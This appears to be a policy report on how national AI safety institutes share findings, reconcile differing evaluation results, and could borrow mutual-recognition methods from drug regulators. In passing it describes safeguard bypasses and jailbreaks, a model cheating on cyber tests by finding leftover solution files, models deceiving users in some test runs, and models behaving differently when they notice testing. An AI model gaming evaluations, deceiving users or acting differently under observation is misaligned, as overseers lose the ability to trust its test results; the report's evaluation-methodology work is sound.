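Britain and Canada have an arrangement that explicitly covers secret information. On 13 October 2026 they renewed a partnership between their institutes that dates from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises better information-sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

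These channels already have secure networks and cleared staff, so the two institutes don't have to build their own. But only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes. France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU would need another route, and originator control would stop Canada from passing on British secrets without Britain's permission. A secure channel also doesn't release UK AISI from its promises to a developer, and the announcement has no procedure for getting a company's consent.

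The two governments also plan regular exchanges on capabilities and evaluation methods. They have committed only to exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

US CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. Developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. By May 2026, US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

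Classified testing makes the results harder to share, and the public has seen few of the 40. In June, the administration told US CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The joint report on Kimi K3 still came out in July, so either the pause had ended or it didn't apply to that report.

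### The secret American framework

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order signed on 2 June, President Trump directed agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. The government and the developer then choose those partners together.

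The 30 days come before the partners' access, so a foreign institute that counted as a trusted partner would get the model after the American agencies. The order does not cover whether a foreign institute can be a trusted partner. It rules out using this part to create a mandatory licence.

Agencies finished the framework in early August, and the White House decided not to publish it. Only participating companies would get the details, which left American allies also unsure what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). At a meeting in early August, officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the final version, so they are relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September.

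Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, describes secure storage for the models, detailed logs of who uses them, and limits on employees' access during the review, which officials from several parts of the administration would carry out. The framework does not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. The September story adds that the framework had no process for companies to report real-world incidents publicly. The Straits Times reported in October that the Trump administration's AI task force had since announced that developers must report security incidents.

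The administration has barely explained why it is keeping the framework secret. The order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the government doesn't have to "broadcast" something just because it is unclassified. Semafor also asked the White House for its reasons but got no response, according to *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

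The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret. If it were published, a developer could train a model to stay just below the threshold, and an adversary could learn which hacking skills the NSA fears most. Neither reason justifies hiding which officials review a model or how a company becomes a trusted partner.

Critics across the political spectrum have made this point. The libertarian Cato Institute accepts that some details must stay secret but wants the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria published. Otherwise, it argues, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators are competent or whether a company won approval through political connections. The left-leaning Center for American Progress says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework does not reassure allies, and warns that a president could secretly favour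 a friendly company.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that critics fear the government is quietly giving some developers a head start. Firms that officials haven't briefed may also stay out of a voluntary scheme they know little about, which would leave their models unreviewed.

A column in Semafor takes a more relaxed view, arguing that the US government doesn't yet have much of a testing method to hide. If that is right, publication would reveal no major secrets but would show allies how little an American review covers.

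The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the US framework for evaluating AI, and the government released 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described these pages as revealing the framework "very partly". In early November, the government declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

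The secrecy also makes it harder for other institutes to plan. If UK AISI learns only that American agencies have reviewed a model, it doesn't know which risks they tested for. The order's benchmark covers only hacking, so a review under the order needn't have included biological weapons. Telling allies which risks a review covered would prevent some duplicate tests without revealing any of the questions.

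### A weakness in an unreleased foreign model

Suppose UK AISI gets an American company's model three weeks before its launch. On the fifth day, the testers find a way of wording requests that makes the model help with producing a dangerous virus in 18 of 20 attempts. Under the rules and frameworks above, UK AISI could share the finding like this:

| Recipient | Before launch | After launch, if the company has fixed it | After launch, if it has not |
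|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything needed to reproduce the attack, straight away | The results of a retest | Any new versions of the attack |
| An ally, such as the Canadian institute | With the developer's consent, the model's name and how serious the weakness is | The scores and the method, through a secure channel | The same, so that it can check the finding |
| The whole Network | Nothing that identifies the model | The type of attack, and the method if every member can protect it | A warning without the method |
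| The public | Nothing | That the weakness existed, how long it took to find, and that the company fixed it | That a serious finding is unresolved, if the access agreement allows it |

The developer gets the results first because nobody else can fix the model. If the transcripts contain classified information about the virus, UK AISI may have to remove some passages or show them only to company staff with clearance. To fix the model, the developer usually needs the wording of the attack more than the biology in the answers.

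Unlike most allies, the American government probably has the model already. UK AISI could ask the company to give the finding to US CAISI directly, which avoids the question of consent. Telling Canada is harder. The Forum's compromise would be to warn of a weakness without naming the model, but so few companies make models this capable that Canadian officials could probably guess which one it was.

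UK AISI should also try the same wording on public models. If it works on them, people in every Network country are at risk now, and there is no reason to wait for the launch. UK AISI could report the weakness to the public models' developers and warn the other members without mentioning the unreleased model.

If a weakness remains unfixed, the Forum suggests sharing the details more widely after a set time, such as 12 months. A deadline gives the company a reason to fix it, but deadlines work badly for open-weight models. Nobody can recall those models, so the method of exploiting the weakness may be as dangerous after a year as on the first day.

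The hardest case is when a company launches without fixing the weakness. UK AISI can't stop the launch, and its agreement may forbid it to warn anyone outside the British government. The institute could negotiate a clause in advance that lets it tell named governments about any serious weakness still unfixed after, for instance, 14 days. A company would be more likely to accept such a clause before anyone had found a weakness.

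### Sharing a conclusion without the evidence

An institute that can't share its questions or methods can often still share its conclusion, but whether that is enough depends on the conclusion.

Take the earlier example of the minister who wants the chance of a dangerous capability, 50% before any testing, to fall below 10%. A partner institute reports that it found nothing, but does not reveal how often its tests miss a real capability:

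| Chance that the tests miss a real capability | Chance that the model has it after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 60% | 38% |

The clean report justifies the release only in the top row, and a minister who sees just the conclusion can't tell which row applies. The partner may not know either, but if it shared its methods, the minister's own experts could judge them.

A report that a model is dangerous needs less supporting evidence than a report that it is safe, because getting a model to do something dangerous is stronger evidence than failing to. Acting on a false report of danger also often does little harm. For example, a health service loses little by updating its software early because of a false alarm.

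Evidence is often safest to share when the recipient needs it most, which is when a report finds no dangerous capability. Evidence that a model has such a capability may include a working attack, while evidence that it lacks one is mostly a record of failed attempts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts think evaluators should be more open when they claim a model lacks a capability. Sharing this evidence can still be risky, because the test questions may be dangerous and a full list of failed attacks would show criminals which ones the testers hadn't tried.

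An institute can also describe its test without sharing it. It could report the number of attempts, the hours spent on elicitation, the margin of error and the kind of access it had. The length of access can vary a lot. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues note, while some evaluators get more than 20 working days.

Two institutes could check their secret tests against each other by each running its own on the same open-weight model and comparing results. If the British test found a skill that the Japanese test missed, Japan would learn of the gap in its test without seeing the British questions. The comparison would be less informative about stronger models, which may fail in different ways.

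Another option is to send the checker to the evidence. A cleared Canadian official on a staff exchange could read transcripts in London and report back on their quality without any file leaving the building. Drug regulators go further and exchange companies' confidential data under agreements with each other.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that government-funded research centres with secure facilities, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres have no stake in the developers' success, so an allied government could put more weight on a conclusion they had checked. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they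 are less independent of the government than of the companies.

Until recipients have some check of this kind, a partner's report of finding no problems is a reason for them to run their own test. That test will be less useful if the partner also withholds its elicitation methods, because the recipients can't tell whether they are trying something new or repeating the same prompts.

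## When institutes get different results

Institutes can check each other's work most easily when the model and the tests are both public, because nobody needs permission to share anything. In October and November 2024, three institutes tested the same public model, got different scores, and worked out most of the reasons.

### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, before the Network's first meeting. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they wanted to learn how to test together, so they accepted benchmarks that were too easy to tell strong models apart. Their experts met every week, wrote down their settings and used both Moonshot and Inspect.

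One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of grade-school mathematics problems in words. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's score came out 6.5 points below the American one:

| Institute | First score | Score after debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
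| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | No change reported |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | No change reported |

The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to token limits and output parsing, which is how the software finds the final answer in the model's text. A model that is good at mathematics can still score poorly if a low token limit cuts it off before it answers, or if a parser that expects a bare number rejects "42 apples".

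On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions that can't be answered from the passage, the teams deliberately chose different prompts. The F1 score combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
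| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | None | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The American team had spent extra time improving its prompts for this test. It changed both the instructions and the reasoning, so the scores can't show which change helped more. The four examples in Singapore's prompt may explain its lead over the UK, since the two teams' prompts were otherwise similar.

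The members reported the spread of scores across prompting strategies instead of choosing one as correct. They were using SQuAD 2.0 to measure how prone the model was to making things up. Reporting the spread was sensible because the scores measure different things. The score from a basic prompt is closer to what an ordinary user would see, while the score from the American prompt shows how well the model can do with careful instructions.

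Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The team had used reasoning examples in English for every language, and members thought that examples in each language might help. Some of the gap in Swahili may therefore come from the test, but there was no second institute's score to compare.

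### The 1.6 points that remained

After the correction, the American and Singaporean scores on GSM8K were 0.2 points apart, but the British score was still 1.6 points below the American one. The pilot's report doesn't explain this gap, define the ± margins or give the number of questions. The standard GSM8K test set has 1,319. For a score p on n questions, the standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves a score, is √(p(1 − p)/n):

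- United Kingdom: √(0.948 × 0.052 / 1,319) = 0.61 points
- United States: √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319) = 0.51 points

These figures round to the published margins, so the institutes almost certainly ran the whole test set and reported standard errors. If the margins were 95% confidence intervals, each institute would have needed at least about 5,000 questions.

The two institutes ran the same questions, so neither could have drawn an easier set. If each had drawn its own sample, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.61² + 0.51²) = 0.80 points, and luck alone would produce a gap this large, two standard errors, about one time in 20.

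A better calculation counts the questions that the model got right at one institute and wrong at the other. The scores imply about 69 wrong answers in the British test and 48 in the American one, a difference of 21. To express the gap in standard errors, divide 21 by the square root of the number of questions on which the two results differed:

| Questions wrong at both institutes | Questions wrong at only one | Size of the gap in standard errors |
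|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117 | 1.9 |
| 24 | 69 | 2.5 |
| 48 | 21 | 4.6 |

The model probably failed the same hard questions at both institutes, so the lower rows are more realistic than the top one. The gap therefore probably reflects a real difference between the set-ups. The worked examples are an obvious possible cause, because the two teams that shared theirs got nearly the same score. The institutes had the logs to check this, but they didn't publish results for each question.

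In February 2026, NIST's *New Report*, which introduces its publication AI 800-3, named the two things a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. The simple standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy. The published ±0.6 is therefore a fair margin for a claim about school mathematics in general, but too wide for deciding whether two institutes got different results on these 1,319 questions.

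The pilot also shows a weakness in debugging by comparison. A low score gets attention because it differs from the others. If the same fault had affected all three institutes, their scores would have matched and they would have had less reason to look for it. Teams that keep correcting their code until the scores agree can also produce agreement that is weak evidence the scores are correct. As a partial remedy, the members discussed registering methods before testing and agreeing on how to report negative results.

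### Five causes of disagreement

The pilot contained a fault, a difference in elicitation and a gap that could have been due to chance. Institutes can also disagree because they measured different things, or because they differ on how worrying the same measurement is.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementation | Singapore's first GSM8K score | Share code and logs, read transcripts, reproduce a known score |
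| Unequal elicitation | The three SQuAD 2.0 scores | Run each other's prompts and settings, report the range |
| Chance | Possibly part of the 1.6-point gap | Use more questions or attempts, compare question by question |
| Different constructs (the things the tests measure) | Skill at hacking against willingness to hack | Report the results separately |
| Different thresholds for concern | One government accepts a risk that another rejects | State thresholds before testing, separate the measurement from the judgement |

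Implementation faults can lie in how an institute runs the model as well as in the test. Hosts often compress an open-weight model to make it cheaper to run, which can make it perform worse. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American institute, CAISI, ran a compressed version of the Chinese open-weight model because the developer seemed to serve that version itself. CAISI then reproduced the developer's scores on two benchmarks to check that the compression and its own settings hadn't lowered the model's performance much.

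A small oversight, such as not reading the developer's instructions, can lower a model's test scores. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, so an institute that missed the prompt would have reported weaker performance.

The best way to reduce the effect of chance on a test score depends on where the variation comes from. In NIST's analysis, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical statements were valid. A model tended to get the same table question right or wrong each time, but its answers to the same logic question varied more. Repeating each question therefore helps more with the logic test, while adding questions helps more with the table test. Researchers at Princeton have urged NIST to make reliability a separate goal of evaluation, alongside accuracy.

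Tests that measure different things can seem to contradict each other, even when one institute runs both. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them. It refused none of ten tasks that asked it, without openly malicious wording, to build working attacks on browser software. If the British institute had run one test and the US institute the other, one might have reported good safeguards and the other none.

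More testing can't resolve a disagreement over thresholds. Suppose two governments accept the same estimate that a model has an 8% chance of having a dangerous capability. One tolerates up to 10% and the other up to 5%, so they will reach opposite decisions. Their institutes should report that they agree on the 8%, or ministers may waste weeks asking for another test.

When the cause is unclear, the institutes could start by grading each other's transcripts. If they give the same transcripts different grades, the problem is in the grading, as it often was when human graders and automated judges disagreed in the joint exercises. If the grades match, each institute can run a sample of the other's prompts on its own system. Any remaining gap suggests a difference in how they host the model, or chance. These checks take little effort for public tests, but for secret ones they require the permissions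 that make sharing difficult.

### How to combine results that differ

The right way to combine different scores depends on the claim they are meant to support. Averaging is often wrong. For example, the average of the three SQuAD 2.0 scores is 77.8, which doesn't describe the model's performance with either a good prompt or a basic one.

The best valid result sets a lower bound on a model's capability, so one institute's success outweighs the others' failures. The failures still show that the skill is hard to elicit, which matters for estimating who could use it.

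The higher of two scores is the more informative one only if it is sound. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 study that found cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model might get a high score without the skill by finding a solution file that the testers left behind. The higher score is therefore a good place to look for an error.

Taking the highest of several noisy scores also overstates a model's true score. Suppose the true score is 50% and five equally good institutes each measure it with a standard error of 3 points. The highest score will average about 53.5%. The institutes can correct this by rerunning the best-scoring method on new questions.

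One confirmed bypass refutes a claim that a safeguard can't be defeated, however many other testers failed to find one. To confirm a bypass, testers should check that it works on the version customers use, that they can repeat it, and that the answers it produces are useful. The last check matters because jailbreaks often made answers to malicious hacking requests less detailed in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2.

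Few developers can honestly claim that their safeguards cannot be bypassed. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that every system UK AISI had tested could be bypassed in some way. Developers can more realistically claim that defeating a safeguard takes a certain amount of skill and time. If one institute needs 40 hours and another needs six, the figure to use is six, because an attacker could find the quicker route too.

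To estimate a tendency, meaning how often a model does something, institutes need to pool their results. Suppose one institute sees a model deceive its user in 3 of 50 runs (6%) and another in 12 of 400 (3%). If they ran the same scenarios, the best estimate is 15 of 450, or 3.3%. Using the higher figure would mean relying on the smaller, less precise study.

Institutes can pool their results only if the runs are comparable. In UK AISI's cyber-testing accident, 8% of runs went wrong by Ticong's count and 21% by Anthropic's. Anthropic counted only the runs with Mythos 5, and adding the two sets would count some runs twice. Even when institutes test the same model, one institute's scenarios may look more like a test than another's, and models sometimes behave differently when they notice they are being tested. In that case, institutes should report a rate for each scenario, or use a statistical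 model that separates the effect of the scenario from that of the institute, as the Network did in July 2025.

Pooling results also can't support a claim that a model never does something. One confirmed case refutes that claim, just as one bypass refutes a claim that safeguards are perfect.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The British and American institutes have both estimated how many months the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months. In May, US CAISI had reported a lag of about 8 months for one of the same models. Both institutes found a closed model of similar ability and counted the months between the two releases.

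| Open model | Who tested it, and on what | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
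| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated network | Weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |

The institutes agree where they measured the same skill. UK AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. UK AISI gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 tasks. CAISI relied on ExploitBench and a set of 285 difficult challenges, along with older benchmarks. Because the institutes used different questions and different limits on effort, their agreement is stronger evidence than two runs of one test would be.

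CAISI's 8-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro can't be compared directly with UK AISI's 5 months for hacking. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and its May report gives no separate lag for hacking. DeepSeek was close to the American models in mathematics, where the tests had become too easy to separate them, but far behind in abstract reasoning, where it scored 46% against 79% for GPT-5.5.

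CAISI used a simplified form of item response theory, a method from school examinations, to combine its tests. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on θ − δ. In the May report, Opus 4.6 scored 999 on the resulting scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A gap of 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about three, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four.

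The same method could put British and American results on one scale, provided the institutes ran some of the same tasks or models. But it assumes that a single number describes a model's ability, and one number for hacking would hide differences between types of task. In UK AISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on separate tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks, which require long chains of steps.

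UK AISI's range of 4 to 7 months therefore reflects two kinds of test and isn't a margin of error. The range also understates how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged on the simulated network, where it did worse than a closed model released 7 months earlier. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also thinks its tests probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

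The lag looks shorter in the developers' own figures. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its model was about level with closed models released two months earlier. Some of CAISI's tests weren't public, so the model was less likely to have been trained on the answers, and CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing results. Z.ai similarly placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

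One small discrepancy has no published explanation. CAISI's assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint report on Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI, released six days later, gave the same model 24%. If the second score had a similar standard error, the gap is about two standard errors of the difference, the same as the simple estimate for GSM8K. Without the settings for both runs, an outsider can't tell whether the gap came from chance, a change in the test or a different way of hosting the model.

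UK AISI believes the gap between open and frontier models is narrowing. Its internal tests had put open models released between January and September 2025 at 6 to 10 months behind. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported a June estimate of five to seven months from Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute. The joint results for Kimi K3 fit the later range, as it completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones in July, close to the 16 that UK AISI had reported for Opus 4.6, a February model. But the two ranges overlap, and the later one is based on two models, so the gap has probably narrowed, but this is not certain.

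When AI progress speeds up, a model can be fewer months behind the leader and still trail it by as much in ability. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports how quickly the length of hacking tasks that models can complete is growing. The institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. A model 7 months behind the leader at the slower rate, or 4 months behind at the faster rate, can complete tasks only about 55% as long as the leader can.

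People defending computer networks should plan around the shortest sound estimate, 4 months, for the same reason that the best result sets the lower bound on capability. Even that estimate may be wrong for the next models, because the 2026 comparisons match open models with closed ones from February or earlier, before the large jumps UK AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. UK AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

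### The Network's guide and the American draft

Better shared methods would prevent some of these disagreements. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, for technical staff who test language models and agents. The draft has sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The July *Best Practice* on automated evaluation from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft and covers the same topics as its first two sections.

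The guide is for independent evaluators, but its advice would also have helped the institutes in the pilot. The Network wants testers to record the model version, the company hosting it, the prompts, the settings, the code version and whether safeguards were on. It also wants them to keep full logs, start with small runs to catch bugs, write down every change they make while improving a prompt, and state how they combine repeated attempts. With such records, the teams could have found Singapore's parsing fault sooner, and readers of the two ExploitBench scores could see what had changed.

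The guide's rule on data is especially useful for elicitation. Testers should divide a benchmark into a handful of questions for exploring, a larger set for tuning prompts, and a final set they don't look at until tuning is over. Otherwise they may fit the prompt to the questions and overstate the model's ability. The American team's 82.7 on SQuAD 2.0 would be more convincing if it came from questions not used for tuning, but the pilot's report doesn't state whether it did.

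The guide suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score, which makes the final score less precise. A 40-puzzle hacking benchmark would leave 8 to 12 puzzles for the final score, and with ten puzzles the standard error on a 50% score is about 16 points. With only a quarter of the GSM8K questions, the gap between the British and American scores would have been one standard error. The guide calls the proportions a rule of thumb, and testers with many questions can tune on a smaller share. Institutes that plan to compare results should agree on the same final questions so that they can compare their scores question by question.

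The guide also recommends using the exploring set to check whether the model's scores roughly match published ones, in case the host is running a damaged version. This won't work as written, because the set has only two to five questions. A model that has dropped from 90% to 70% will still get at least four out of five right more than half the time. CAISI's method of reproducing a published score on a whole benchmark is much more reliable.

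The largest limitation is the guide's scope. It covers tests with automatic grading, mostly of capability, and leaves out the following:

- agents, although much of the advice applies to them
- safeguard tests
- tendencies
- assessments that need specialist experts
- studies of uplift, meaning how much a model helps a person compared with something like an internet search
- open-ended tests in realistic settings
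- building new tests
- interpreting results

Many of the most important findings so far, including the network break-ins and the jailbreaks, come from kinds of testing on this list. Because the guide leaves out interpretation, it also has no advice on combining conflicting results. If two institutes followed it perfectly and got 73% and 83%, they would not know which figure to give a minister.

The United States is filling some of these gaps on its own. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about uplift. By then the American institute had begun to appear under the name CAISSI, as in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which covered a new chemistry benchmark from the company Scale. If the Network later adopts such American drafts, as it did with AI 800-2, its members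 will share methods that they did not have an equal part in writing.

### Who can settle a dispute

No international body appears to have the power to decide between two institutes' results. Britain coordinates the Network, but according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the Coordinator's role is to support cooperation and guide work on shared methods. Neither the members' February 2026 consensus nor the July guide contains a procedure for disputes. The EU's AI Office can reach its own conclusion and enforce it under European law, but that doesn't bind Britain or the United States. EU drug regulators can send a disagreement to arbitration.

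The Network would also have difficulty judging disputes impartially, because its members have interests in the outcome. In February, CAISI said it would keep advocating in the Network for American interests as well as for rigorous measurement. Most disputed models will be American, so a ruling against the American institute could have commercial consequences.

In practice, institutes settle disagreements as they did in the pilot, by exchanging code and logs until they find the cause. That worked because the model and the questions were public and the three teams were willing to work on it for weeks. If two institutes disagreed about an unreleased model after running secret tests, they might be unable to exchange their evidence. The developer, which may have both sets of findings, would then be the only party able to compare them, but it would also have the most to gain from believing the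 more reassuring set.

There is a reasonable case against creating a referee. Scientists don't usually need one, and a body that rules on the "correct" result might discard an outlier that turns out to be right, which would be a serious mistake for claims about dangerous capabilities. To avoid this, the institutes could instead agree in advance to exchange a sample of transcripts whenever their findings conflict, let a third institute rerun the disputed test, and publish both results, with the cause if they find it. For secret tests, the third institute would need cleared staff and the developer's consent, so the institutes would have to choose it before a dispute began.

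## Accepting another regulator's work: medicines

Drug regulators have accepted parts of each other's work for more than 40 years. They accept laboratory studies and factory inspections from abroad, and some divide the review of a new drug among themselves. They seldom accept another country's final approval to sell a drug. Regulators in the EU have a formal way to settle disagreements, which the AI institutes lack.

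To get that approval, a company has to show how it makes the drug and what the drug did in laboratory studies, animal studies and trials with people. The regulator assesses this evidence, inspects the factory, and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks and for which patients.

| Part of the work | Who accepts it from abroad | What each authority still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | OECD members and some other countries | Which studies to demand, and what the results mean |
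| Factory inspections | The EU and the United States | What to do about the findings, and whether to inspect anyway |
| Assessment of one part of an application | Regulators in work-sharing schemes | Whether to approve the drug |
| Approval | EU countries, under shared law | Whether the drug poses a serious risk to public health |

### Safety studies and the OECD rule

The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) is a binding rule on safety tests of chemicals, including medicines. It requires each member country to accept a study from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The Test Guidelines now contain more than 160 agreed test methods. The Principles cover how a laboratory plans, records and archives its work. They require each study to have one director who is responsible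 for it, and a quality-assurance team that takes no part in the study but checks that the laboratory follows the rules.

The OECD sums up the system as "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere". Each country can still interpret the results for itself, and it decides which studies a company has to submit. So two regulators could accept the same rat study but disagree about whether it shows that a dose is safe for people. The system also doesn't cover clinical trials, which usually provide the main evidence that a drug works.

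Countries need some assurance that foreign laboratories follow the standards. In 1989 OECD members agreed on a framework for recognising each other's checks on laboratories. Countries outside the OECD have been able to join the system since 1997, and seven, including Argentina, Brazil and India, had become full members by June 2021, according to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021).

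The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system, which it runs, saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year across all chemicals. Members have amended the Test Guidelines almost every year to keep up with the science, and the savings depend on this upkeep.

### Factory inspections between the EU and the United States

The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but never fully put the agreement into practice. One sign of trouble was that the text, according to Arnold & Porter's *Impact of the EU-US Mutual Recognition Agreement on Pharmaceutical Product Inspections* (2017), contained two definitions of good manufacturing practice, the standard that inspectors check factories against.

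In 2017 the EU and the US replaced the part of their agreement that covers medicines. The new text, in *Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017), has one definition and a procedure for deciding which inspectorates to trust. The EU had to assess only the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while the FDA had to assess 28 national authorities, because each EU country inspects its own factories and Britain was still a member.

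Each national authority sent the FDA an audit report on its inspectorate, four inspection reports, the training records of the inspectors who wrote them, a questionnaire on conflicts of interest and a list of its factories. The FDA could send an observer to the audit. The FDA then judged whether the authority had the legal power, money, skills and independence to do the job, and could act against a bad factory. The authority didn't have to follow the same procedures as the FDA.

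The text also set 1 November 2017 as the date when recognition of inspections would begin, provided the FDA had recognised at least eight authorities by then. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates drug regulation in the EU, reported in *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017) that the FDA recognised the eighth on that date. The arrangement would lapse on 15 July 2019 if every country had sent its documents on time and the FDA hadn't finished assessing them. The FDA recognised the last authority, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019.

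The FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* lists some authorities whose inspections the FDA recognizes only in part. Malta's inspections don't count for sterile drugs, for example. Slovakia's count only for chemically made active ingredients of drugs that patients swallow, and only if the factory makes a single product. The FDA could therefore trust an inspectorate for simple factories without trusting it for difficult ones.

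Under the agreement, accepting an inspection document means relying on its factual findings. If French inspectors report mould in a factory, the FDA accepts that finding and decides for itself whether to block the factory's drugs. The agreement is therefore a form of mutual recognition, because each side has promised in advance to accept the other's reports. It is also a form of reliance, because each side still makes its own decisions.

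Either side can reject a report because of serious inconsistencies in it or specific evidence of danger to patients, but must give its reasons. It can also suspend its recognition of an authority or send its own inspectors, though the agreement treats such visits as exceptions and requires written notice. An authority has 30 days to hand over a report on a factory whose products are already on sale. The FDA requires an audit of each recognised authority every five to six years.

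The EU and the FDA each have one vote on a joint committee whose decisions must be unanimous, and no outside body can settle a dispute between them. If they couldn't agree on the FDA's assessment of a European authority, the EU could declare a formal disagreement, and the arrangement would end three months later.

The agreement has also removed some repeated laboratory tests. Since 11 July 2019, EU importers haven't had to retest each batch of a human medicine made in the United States, provided that the manufacturer tested it there and certifies the result. The EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) describes two more recent changes:

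- Since 1 October 2025, EU authorities have been able to rely on FDA inspections outside the United States, for instance in India or China. They decide case by case, and can postpone their own inspection if the FDA's is good enough.
- On 29 May 2026 the FDA finished assessing the EU's authorities for veterinary medicines, which ended the retesting of American veterinary medicines too.

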